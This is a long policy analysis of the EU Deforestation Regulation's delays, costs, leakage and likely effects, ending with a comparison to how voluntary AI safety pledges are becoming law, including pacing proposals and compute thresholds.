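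Trade pressure mattered in 2024, since the Commission cited its partners' preparations. But foreign governments had criticised the law since 2021 without getting it delayed. By autumn 2024, 20 of the 27 EU governments were complaining too, more than the 15 needed to meet the country threshold for a Council majority. The law firm Linklaters lists member states, trading partners and companies as sources of repeated pressure. All three were pushing for the same thing at the same time, so it is hard to say how much influence each had. I think the EU governments mattered most, because they could vote on the law.

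The change in Parliament's majority explains the attempts to rewrite the law better than it explains the delays. After the 2024 election, the EPP and the three groups to its right held 377 of 719 filled seats, according to HowTheyVote.eu. They could pass amendments without the centre or left if nearly all their members turned up and voted together. But a delay alone had much wider support, and passed by 546 votes to 97.

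The EPP could draw on the same right-leaning majority in both years, but only the 2025 amendment changed the companies' duties. To change them, the EPP needed either the Commission or the Council to be open to changes beyond the dates. In 2024, the Commission proposed changing only the dates, and the Council's ambassadors insisted on that text. In 2025, the Commission's proposal included new filing rules, and the ambassadors wanted changes of their own.

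### What the delays cost companies that had prepared

Delara Burkhardt, the Socialists' negotiator, said the 2024 amendments had created uncertainty for companies trying to comply, according to European Interest's *S&Ds: EPP and the far-right attack on landmark EU Deforestation Law*. Parliament dropped those amendments within weeks, but later changes made some companies' preparations unnecessary. A publisher that had set up a system to trace the paper in its imported books learned in December 2025 that the law no longer covered books. A leather importer had three years to prepare before learning that its products would be exempt.

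Companies that still have to comply had to redo some of their work. In 2024 the Commission published a technical interface that let them connect their own software to the database, and in 2026 it updated the specifications. A large retailer that had built a system for filing its own statements no longer needed most of it. The Commission's savings estimate left out one-off costs like these, which companies do not get back when the rules are simplified.

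Not all of the spending was wasted. The cut-off date never moved, so a map of a cocoa farm made in 2024 is still useful if the boundaries are the same. Companies that supply demanding customers may have needed much of the information anyway.

But companies that waited often did better. In the earlier example of two soy importers, the careless one would have saved €240,000 over the two-year delay and could have bought its software after the EU simplified the rules. Companies that remember this have a reason to put off preparing for future EU deadlines, including the December 2027 deadline for instant coffee.

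## What the law has changed so far and what it may fail to change

Companies do not have to obey the Deforestation Regulation until 30 December 2026, so all its effects so far come from preparation. Companies have traced more of their goods, and some producing countries have begun to map their farms. Forecasts suggest the regulation will prevent almost none of the clearing for soy and about a fifth of the clearing for cocoa.

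### What companies have done in advance

The Forest 500 now assesses 500 companies and includes cocoa, coffee and rubber. Global Canopy's *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation* (2026) reports that in the latest round, 68 of the 500 mention the law in public documents about forest loss, and 45 of the 500 give it as a reason for work they did in 2025 to trace their goods. The number of companies with a tracing system rose for eight of the nine commodities assessed.

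Company action rose from a low level. Only 23 percent of companies near the start of the supply chain and 14 percent of those near the end report having any tracing system, according to Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026). Only 120 companies say that more than half their volume of at least one commodity is free of deforestation and other land conversion.

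Global Canopy sorts the companies into 19 leaders, a "late majority" of 313, and 168 laggards with no commitments. The late majority have made only partial commitments, weak progress or both, so their number doesn't show how many companies are preparing for the law. Of the 313, 132 reported more progress in 2025 than in 2024. Global Canopy's earlier report, *Companies profit, forests fall, everyone pays the price*, counted 16 leaders and 316 companies in the late majority, so the totals have hardly changed. The share of companies with commitments for all their commodities is 29 percent, the same as in 2023, when the Forest 500 covered fewer companies and crops.

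It is hard to tell how much of the new tracing the law caused. A company that planned to map its farms anyway has good reason to mention the law, while others may be preparing without saying so publicly. The law also covered all nine commodities in 2025, so none of them can serve as a comparison for that year. Leather may soon provide one. Inditex, Puma, BMW and Volkswagen were among the companies that had improved their leather tracing by April 2026, three months before the Commission removed leather from the law. If leather tracing now stalls while cocoa tracing keeps growing, the law was probably responsible for much of the progress.

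Some companies have prepared for the EU's rules without changing much elsewhere. Global Canopy lists the Brazilian meat-packer Minerva among 14 companies that weakened their efforts in 2025, because Minerva had reworded its commitments to cover only illegal deforestation. Minerva told Mongabay that it had not backtracked and was well placed to meet the EU's rules. Even with the reworded commitments, it could meet them by sending Europe beef from old pasture and selling the rest to other buyers.

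Deforestation linked to EU imports has fallen. Trase reports modest declines for cocoa, coffee and soy but none for cattle products, and attributes the fall partly to voluntary efforts and the incoming law. However, the decline began years before the EU adopted the law in 2023, so the law can explain only the last part.

### Farm maps and the farmers they may exclude

Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, which grow 61 percent of the world's cocoa, are mapping every cocoa plot and building national tracing systems (Boysen 2025, *The Impact of the EU Deforestation Regulation on Cocoa Markets*, a working paper from the Commission's research centre). Tina Schneider of the World Resources Institute told Mongabay that companies find it easier to comply where a government runs one coordinated system, even an imperfect one. She gave Ghana's tracking of cocoa and wood as examples.

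But some farms are illegal even if they are accurately mapped. Boysen cites satellite research which found that 30 percent of the cocoa area in Côte d'Ivoire and 7 percent in Ghana lies inside protected areas, where growing cocoa breaks national law. Cocoa grown there fails the EU's legality test no matter how old the trees are. These farms make up about a fifth of the two countries' cocoa land, so many poor farmers will probably lose their European buyers once accurate maps show where their farms are.

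Inaccurate maps could exclude farmers who have done nothing wrong. For example, a map might show cocoa planted under shade trees in 2010 as forest in 2020. If the farmer later thins the shade, the plot may look newly deforested. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026), a collection of reporting from Brazil, Ghana, Southeast Asia and elsewhere, identifies data accuracy, complicated supply chains and fairness to smallholders as persistent problems.

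Concern about buyers abandoning smallholders far exceeds the evidence that they are doing so. *Extra time for deforestation* (Grabbe and Moffat, 2024) found little published research on how the import ban would affect supply chains. The cost of mapping does give buyers a reason to prefer large farms. *Costly Regulation, Minimal Results* (Sharma and Villoria, 2025) cites an estimate of $30 to $40 per plot. For the 75-tonne soy plot in the earlier cargo example, that is about 50 cents a tonne. For a cocoa plot that yields one tonne (an invented figure), it is $30 to $40 a tonne, or about 2 percent of the average price farmers received in 2019.

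A buyer or a government could afford that, especially since most plots need mapping only once. The EU's help is small by comparison. The Commission and several member states have announced €70 million to help smallholders and poorer countries adjust. Divided among the five to six million smallholders who grow 90 percent of the world's cocoa, that would come to €12 to €14 each, with nothing left for coffee, rubber or palm oil.

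### How much deforestation the Commission expected to prevent

In its 2021 forecast, the Commission assumed that the law would reduce EU-linked deforestation, projected at 248,000 hectares a year, by at least 29 percent, or 71,920 hectares. Sharma and Villoria put this reduction at 0.72 percent of annual global deforestation.

The Commission's starting figure now looks too high. Trase's estimate for 2021–2023 is less than half of it, at 112,500 hectares a year, and a 29 percent cut would save about 32,600 hectares a year. Trase's figure is probably an underestimate, and companies' preparations for the law may already have reduced it a little. Even so, some of the savings the Commission expected may have been from deforestation that never happened.

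The law can also affect only the goods it covers. Zantow attributes 85 percent of the forest loss linked to EU imports to six of the seven commodities, although the figure on another World Resources Institute page is 58 percent. Grabbe and Moffat cite a figure close to the higher one for all seven commodities between 2005 and 2017. Zantow adds that six countries account for nearly 74 percent of the deforestation linked to the covered goods, so inspectors could concentrate on a few supply chains.

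How much the law reduces the EU's deforestation footprint will depend on how well governments enforce it. *Expanding the toolkit*, a modelling study by Finland's public innovation fund Sitra, estimates that the footprint would fall by about a fifth under an unambitious approach and about two thirds under an ambitious one. By that estimate, a 29 percent cut is a fairly cautious assumption.

But all these figures measure deforestation linked to what Europe buys, and a log that European importers refuse may still go to a sawmill elsewhere.

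### How EU imports can become cleaner while clearing continues

Leakage is the shift of harmful production to buyers, products or places that a rule does not cover. In 2019 the world grew 4.7 million tonnes of cocoa beans. Boysen estimates that 44 percent, about 2.1 million tonnes, were traceable, while the EU consumed the equivalent of 1.6 million tonnes. If the traceable beans all meet the EU's rules, traders could supply the EU only from farms that already comply and sell the remaining beans elsewhere. The EU's imports would then be free of deforestation without any farmer changing how they grow cocoa.

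Whether this happens depends largely on how much of each crop the EU buys. The table shows Grabbe and Moffat's figures for 2015–2022 next to each commodity's share of deforestation caused by farming.

| Commodity | EU share of world net imports | Share of farm-driven deforestation |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 41% | 4% together with cocoa and rubber |
| Cocoa | 35% | See coffee |
| Rubber | 24% | See coffee |
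| Cattle products | 22% | 40% (beef) |
| Palm oil | 19% | 9% |
| Soy | 14% | 5% |

Europe has the most influence over coffee and cocoa, which cause little of the world's deforestation. Its share of the cattle trade is fairly large, but countries such as Brazil eat most of the beef they produce. The EU accounted for 15 percent of the deforestation linked to international trade in 2019–2021, or 190,500 hectares a year, according to Grabbe and Moffat. That is about 3 percent of all farm-driven deforestation, which includes clearing for goods consumed in the country that produces them.

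In its impact assessment, the Commission said that the EU should work with producing countries on the causes of deforestation and persuade other large consumers to adopt similar rules, partly to limit leakage.

### A soy model with almost no effect

Sharma and Villoria studied soy with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of each market and the cost of trading between them. They used data from 90 countries to estimate how strongly soy trade responds to tariffs, then treated the EU law as an extra tariff. In simplified form:

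*trade after the law = trade before × (1 + extra cost)^γ*

The exponent *γ* is about −1.9 for soybeans and −6.2 for soybean cake, the meal used in animal feed, though the soybean estimate is imprecise. If nothing else changed, a 6 percent increase in cost would reduce a flow of soybeans by about 10 percent and a flow of cake by about 30 percent. In the full model, buyers and sellers can also look for other partners.

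In the first scenario, every country complies, and selling to the EU costs all outside suppliers 6 percent more. European buyers gain little by switching between them, so trade hardly changes and the main effect is higher prices for those buyers.

In the second scenario, Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay refuse to comply and lose the EU market altogether. The United States nearly triples its soybean exports to Europe, while Brazil sells 12 percent more soybeans and about thirteen times as much soybean cake to China. The three countries' total exports do not change significantly. European soybean prices rise by 51 percent according to the paper's introduction and by 60 percent according to its results.

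Sharma and Villoria conclude that the law is largely ineffective at reducing soy exports from the three countries. But their model holds each country's total soy supply fixed, so farmers cannot respond to lower prices by growing less. The model can therefore show where the soy goes, but not how much forest farmers would clear. Sharma and Villoria describe their result as short-run for this reason.

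The second scenario is also unlikely. About 95 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon and the Cerrado in 2020 was deforestation-free, according to research they cite, so Brazilian traders could keep most of their European business if they can prove where their beans came from. Sending those beans to Europe and the rest to China would be much cheaper than giving up the European market, and would put even less pressure on farmers who clear forest. The three countries send only about 8 percent of their soy exports to the EU. *Emissions leakage and economic losses may undermine deforestation-linked oil crop import restrictions* (2025) also predicts that the EU's restrictions on soy and palm oil will have little effect, because the EU's share of world demand is small and shrinking.

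Clearing can also move within a country. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimated that 43 to 50 percent of the deforestation avoided by Brazilian soy policies reappears elsewhere in Brazil. That is a large loss, but it leaves at least half the benefit. Applying a leakage rate of one half to the forecasts for the EU law gives a rough idea of what might remain:

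| Deforestation linked to the EU without the law | Cut | Hectares saved a year, no leakage | If half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248,000 hectares (Commission, for 2030) | 29% | 71,920 | About 36,000 |
| 248,000 hectares (Commission, for 2030) | 12% | 29,760 | About 15,000 |
| 112,500 hectares (Trase, 2021–2023) | 29% | About 32,600 | About 16,300 |
| 112,500 hectares (Trase, 2021–2023) | 12% | 13,500 | About 6,800 |

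The 12 percent cut comes from the low end of the Commission's estimates for the Timber Regulation. Farming and plantations replace about 5.6 million hectares of forest a year, so even the largest number in the table is just over 1 percent of that area.

### A cocoa model with a larger one

Boysen finds a much stronger effect for cocoa. His model recreates the 2019 world market and estimates how it would have differed if the law had been in place long enough for everyone to adjust. It treats traceable cocoa as compliant and puts a prohibitive tariff on all other cocoa entering the EU. It then adds three costs for farmers and traders who comply:

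- $75 a tonne for tracing beans and keeping them separate
- 30 percent higher growing costs, because farmers can no longer plant on the fertile soil of newly cleared forest
- a 6 percent loss of output from ending child labour, which national laws forbid

In this model, deforestation for cocoa falls by 21 percent worldwide, or about 32,000 hectares a year. EU consumption accounted for 34.5 percent of this deforestation at the start, so 38 percent of the possible reduction is lost to leakage. World cocoa production falls by 4 percent and the price farmers receive rises by about 15 percent, which leaves growers in every region better off on average. Farmers outside the compliant chain also gain, because their price rises by 11 percent.

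The law has a larger effect in this model than in the soy model, partly because Europe consumes a third of the world's cocoa. Boysen also assumes that buyers and sellers have lasting relationships and that beans differ in taste and quality, so traders cannot reroute everything as they do in the arithmetic above, and some growers have to start complying.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that traceable cocoa causes no deforestation. When Boysen runs the model with the ban alone, before adding the three costs, world cocoa production hardly changes but deforestation still falls by 23 percent, because the model counts each tonne that moves from untraceable to traceable production as no longer causing any. In reality, a farmer could file a map of an old plot and clear a new one to supply other buyers. Boysen acknowledges that some traceable cocoa causes deforestation and that the effect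 would be smaller if Europe already buys more than its share of traceable beans. He also acknowledges that the evidence on costs is so weak that the figures are only indicative.

Cocoa is also too small a crop for this to reduce global deforestation much. A saving of 32,000 hectares is less than 1 percent of the forest lost to farming each year, though it would matter a great deal in West Africa, where little forest is left.

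### Whether other countries will follow

Supporters of the law can reply that Europe is only the first market to adopt such rules, and that leakage should shrink as others follow. The models support the claim about leakage. When Boysen adds the United States and Canada, cocoa deforestation falls by 42 percent instead of 21, although the two countries account for a smaller share of that deforestation than the EU does. Leakage drops from 38 to 25 percent because sellers of untraceable cocoa have fewer markets left.

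*Deforestation-free trade* (Zamani and Pelikan, 2026) uses a model of the world economy up to 2034 to compare European and worldwide rules for most of the covered goods. If only the EU restricts imports, its imports of oilseeds such as soy fall by 34 percent, but production in high-deforestation countries falls by only 0.5 percent. If every importer restricts goods from those countries, their oilseed production falls by 22.5 percent and their beef production by 16 percent.

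In Zamani and Pelikan's model, even the worldwide rule reduces total forest area by 3.6 million hectares, because managed forest shrinks by 18.1 million hectares while unmanaged forest grows by 14.5 million. One reason is that they model the rules as a tariff on everything from a high-deforestation country, including crops from century-old fields. The EU law accepts those crops, which gives farmers a reason to leave forest standing that a tariff would not. Because the model leaves out this incentive, the study is better evidence about trade than about land.

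The UK should be one of the easiest countries to persuade to adopt similar rules, because it trades heavily with the EU and the Deforestation Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. The environment department's policy paper *The UK's approach to deforestation regulations* (Defra, 2026), updated on 11 November, sets out the government's plans for Great Britain.

| | EU law | Plan for Great Britain |
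|---|---|---|
| Commodities | Cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood | The same seven |
| Coordinates of the land | Required | Required |
| Test for the goods | Legal, and from land not deforested after 2020 | Legal under local law |
| Companies covered | Mainly the first seller in the EU | Users of these goods with annual turnover above £1 million |
| Start | 30 December 2026 for large companies | Legislation expected in 2027 |

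Britain is copying the EU's paperwork but not yet its main rule, that products must be deforestation-free. The government says it intends to move towards such a standard "in due course" but gives no date. The paperwork is still useful because a company that already holds the coordinates of every plot could meet a stricter test at little extra cost.

In 2021 the UK's Environment Act gave ministers the power to make these rules, and five years later the government is still consulting on them. China is a much harder case because it buys more than 60 percent of the world's imported soybeans and has no comparable need to match European rules.

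Companies could also extend the law's effect beyond Europe. Boysen suggests that a firm which sells mostly to Europe may find it cheaper to make its whole supply chain compliant than to run two. This is plausible for cocoa, but soy traders sell most of their beans elsewhere, and they resisted storing beans separately even for Europe because of the cost.

Action by producing countries may reduce deforestation more than action by other importers. In Boysen's model, cocoa deforestation falls by 48 percent if Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana apply the EU standard to their entire crop and clear cocoa out of protected areas. It falls by less if the United States and Canada join the EU instead. But cocoa production in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana also falls by 24 percent, so their governments would be asking a lot of their farmers.

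### Whether the law can replace the Soy Moratorium

The main traders left the Amazon Soy Moratorium in January 2026, and two months later a commentary in the Malaysian Palm Oil Board's *Palm News* (2026) described it as "now-suspended". Traders could legally rejoin, but they would risk losing state tax benefits.

The EU law is a weak substitute for the Amazon soy pact, because Europe buys much less Amazon soy than the pact's signatories did. The law also has no equivalent of the signatories' shared list of blocked farms, so each importer checks only the farms that supply its own shipments.

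The law covers beef and other goods that the Moratorium left out, and traders cannot opt out of it when a state government pressures them. These advantages would matter much more if China or Brazil adopted a similar rule.

If the EU had kept to its original schedule, the law would have applied to large importers for a year by the time the traders left the Moratorium. The EU postponed the law twice, so for almost all of 2026 neither it nor the Moratorium kept soy from newly cleared Amazon land out of Europe. The cut-off date did not change, so the law will still bar later harvests from that land, but a farmer who had watched both postponements might reasonably have doubted that the law would ever apply.

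WWF (2025) estimates that a one-year delay adds 16.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions to the EU's imports. The actual effect on the climate is probably smaller, because other buyers would have taken some of the same goods if the EU had refused them. Wood was still partly regulated throughout the delay, because the Timber Regulation banned illegally logged timber.

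## What the path from pledge to law suggests for AI

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, and the EU and California now have laws on some of the same subjects. People debating AI rules do not appear to cite the Deforestation Regulation as a precedent, so the comparisons below are inferences.

### How far AI has travelled the same path

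In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft and report publicly on the models' limits. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. Each company would publish a safety framework by February 2025 setting out the levels of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below those levels.

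A safety framework is a company's own rulebook, which usually names dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes how the company tests for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Like zero-deforestation pledges, the frameworks vary in strictness, and a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The careful soy importer described earlier faces much the same choice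 when its rival cuts prices.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

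California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

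| Stage | Forest commodities | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First large industry pledge | Soy Moratorium, July 2006 | White House commitments, July 2023 |
| International pledge with a deadline | New York Declaration, September 2014 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
| Binding law | Deforestation Regulation, May 2023 | EU AI Act, June 2024; California's SB 53, September 2025 |
| First postponement | December 2024 | July 2026, for the AI Act's high-risk duties |
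| Duties apply | December 2026 for large companies | August 2025 for new general-purpose models in the EU; January 2026 in California; December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems |

The stages overlap much more for AI than they did for forests. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so the weakness of those pledges cannot have prompted it. The duties for general-purpose models came during the negotiations and fit the forest pattern somewhat better.

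### Companies that want rules for their rivals

Some chocolate makers wanted a deforestation law because rivals that had promised nothing could undercut them. AI companies now make a similar argument, that a lab loses ground to the others if it slows down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 signers, including senior executives. They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), which is a milder request than asking for a slowdown now. OpenAI endorsed the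 letter as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and broader controls on the pace of development. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

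David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. He is right up to a point. In an invented example where assessments, tests and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, and a startup with $40 million spends half. The European forest owner who spends €100 on paperwork for a €3,000 sale of logs has the same problem on a smaller scale.

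A size threshold deals with most of this. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The remaining argument is about where to set the threshold. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, because it would treat every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Drafters could meet that objection by changing the threshold and keeping the rest of the bill.

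Amodei's outline also includes provisions that a company seeking only protection from competitors would probably omit. The government could block internal training as well as releases. According to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. The soy associations, by contrast, accepted due diligence but fought any new right to sue. These points weaken the charge of capture but don't refute it, because a leading company can still gain from a rule that slows the rivals just behind it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission took a similar view of the soy traders when it adopted their idea of mandatory due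 diligence but rejected their rules on mixing beans.

The parallel is weakest for government. In Brussels, the Commission and Parliament wanted a stricter law than many of the companies it would bind did, whereas in Washington it is the government that is reluctant to regulate. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks had by then passed since Amodei's first essay without any new law. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that AI safety was the companies' responsibility, and Sacks told the labs that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*.

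The midterm elections may change this. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his own company. AI companies that ask for regulation still lack a counterpart to the European Commission, which was ready to write the deforestation bill.

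AI companies that cannot get a law passed could agree among themselves to slow down, as the soy traders agreed not to buy soy from deforested land. Such an agreement is risky under competition law. In 2025, Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the Soy Moratorium's signatories, treating the pact as a possible cartel. AI labs have asked Congress for antitrust protection. Saunders writes that legislation to grant it already existed in September, though the AI measure heading for a vote that week was about electricity bills.

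### Turning company practice into law

The idea for the Deforestation Regulation's cut-off date came from private schemes. AI laws have borrowed from company practice more directly. SB 53 requires a framework much like the one the Seoul signatories had promised to publish, and the EU's code of practice also calls for one.

But SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments the month after the law took effect, and the law did not prevent this. A similar deforestation law would let each importer choose its own cut-off date and move it to a later date with an explanation.

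Some newer practices have moved quickly from promise to proposed law. In September Amodei suggested that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The White House accord recommended similar steps that month. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wanted a law to require them.

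The speed limit is at an earlier stage. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much stronger model to help improve future models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. As a trial, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to help improve future models for 14 days after training it. It has also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by six weeks.

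Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Status | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Proposed for law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's trial | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

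These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers keep up the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay slows progress by only two or three days, because other research continues during the delay, though he thinks this may be slightly too low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares the offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90.

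A short trial can still help people drafting a law. It may show whether a company can keep its best model out of one kind of research, how staff decide which projects count, and what is lost by waiting. The early company pledges similarly showed that traders could map supplier farms.

Researchers could estimate how much forest the Soy Moratorium saved by comparing its territory with similar land outside it. Nobody has a comparable estimate for safety frameworks or embedded evaluators, because there is no similar AI industry without them to use as a comparison and the worst harms have not happened. Lawmakers who required these measures would be copying practices that companies have tried, without knowing how much good they do.

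Amodei has a separate argument for voluntary practice, the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Campaigns against well-known brands spread zero-deforestation pledges in roughly the same way, but years later many exposed companies still had none. Such pressure works mainly on companies that care what recruits, customers or campaigners think of them.

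### Plot coordinates and training compute

An inspector who has a plot's coordinates can check satellite images for recent clearing. The nearest equivalent in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that lawmakers have largely assumed that AI advances through ever larger training runs. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and most startups cannot afford to come near the legal threshold.

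| Rule | Threshold in operations | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with the strictest duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, with more for developers that have high revenue |
| Draft federal bill described by Sacks, October 2026 | 10²⁵ | Treatment as a frontier model |

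Compute is an indirect sign of harm, because it indicates how capable a model may be, and capability in turn indicates how much damage the model might do. Under the Deforestation Regulation, inspectors look for the harm itself, which is the clearing of forest.

The first of those steps has become less reliable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, which would put them below California's threshold. The figure includes the later stages of training, and many of the models used considerably less, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had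 trained even one model above the threshold, but some very capable models might avoid the duties that apply to individual models.

The problem grows as developers learn to get the same results from less computing. If they need *g* times less each year, then:

*compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ gᵗ*

Suppose *g* is 3. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and shortly afterwards would fall below the EU's lower threshold as well. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch, so it would need updating, unlike the plot coordinates used to trace deforestation. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more of the small firms that Sacks worries about. The EU has some flexibility, since the Commission can change its threshold and can also designate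 a model that falls below it.

Researchers and companies have proposed other things to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could presumably stop pretraining at the agreed loss and keep improving the model in the second stage.

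In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring how a company uses its chips instead of measuring its models. Each developer would log the hours its chips spend on every use and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent and leaves 51 percent for serving customers. They acknowledge that a company under pressure could cheat under the basic version, for instance by mislabelling its work, and estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

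Such a rule needs a definition of "capabilities" work, just as the Deforestation Regulation needed a definition of forest. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently and companies cannot get around by relabelling projects. They would rather include some harmless research than miss research that speeds up AI. The EU made a similar choice with its definition of forest, which is crude but easy to check from a distance.

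AI is harder for outsiders to check because the company holds almost all the evidence. A campaigner can find a newly cleared soy field on a public satellite image, but has no such view of a training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Outsiders cannot confirm these figures without the company's cooperation.

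Even generous access may not settle the matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Importers face doubtful cases too, such as cocoa grown under shade trees, and satellites cannot show whether a farmer paid taxes, but importers can drop a doubtful plot and buy elsewhere. A developer with doubtful safety evidence has to either shelve an expensive model or take the risk.

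### Deadlines that people race to beat

The EU put its cut-off date in the past partly so that landowners could not rush to clear forest before it. AI laws usually apply from a future date, which makes such a rush more likely. Developers of general-purpose models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most high-risk systems already on sale when the high-risk duties begin, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. These rules give a company with a weak product a reason to launch it early.

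If the exemption for AI systems already on the market moves with the start date, postponing the rules also exempts every system that reaches the market during the extra months. The Deforestation Regulation avoided this problem by keeping its cut-off date fixed through both delays.

An AI law could do something similar. Lawmakers cannot untrain a model, but on the day they propose a bill, they could announce that any large model trained from then on will need a full risk assessment before anyone may sell or use it after the law takes effect. Developers would gain little by hurrying, and they would know to keep good records.

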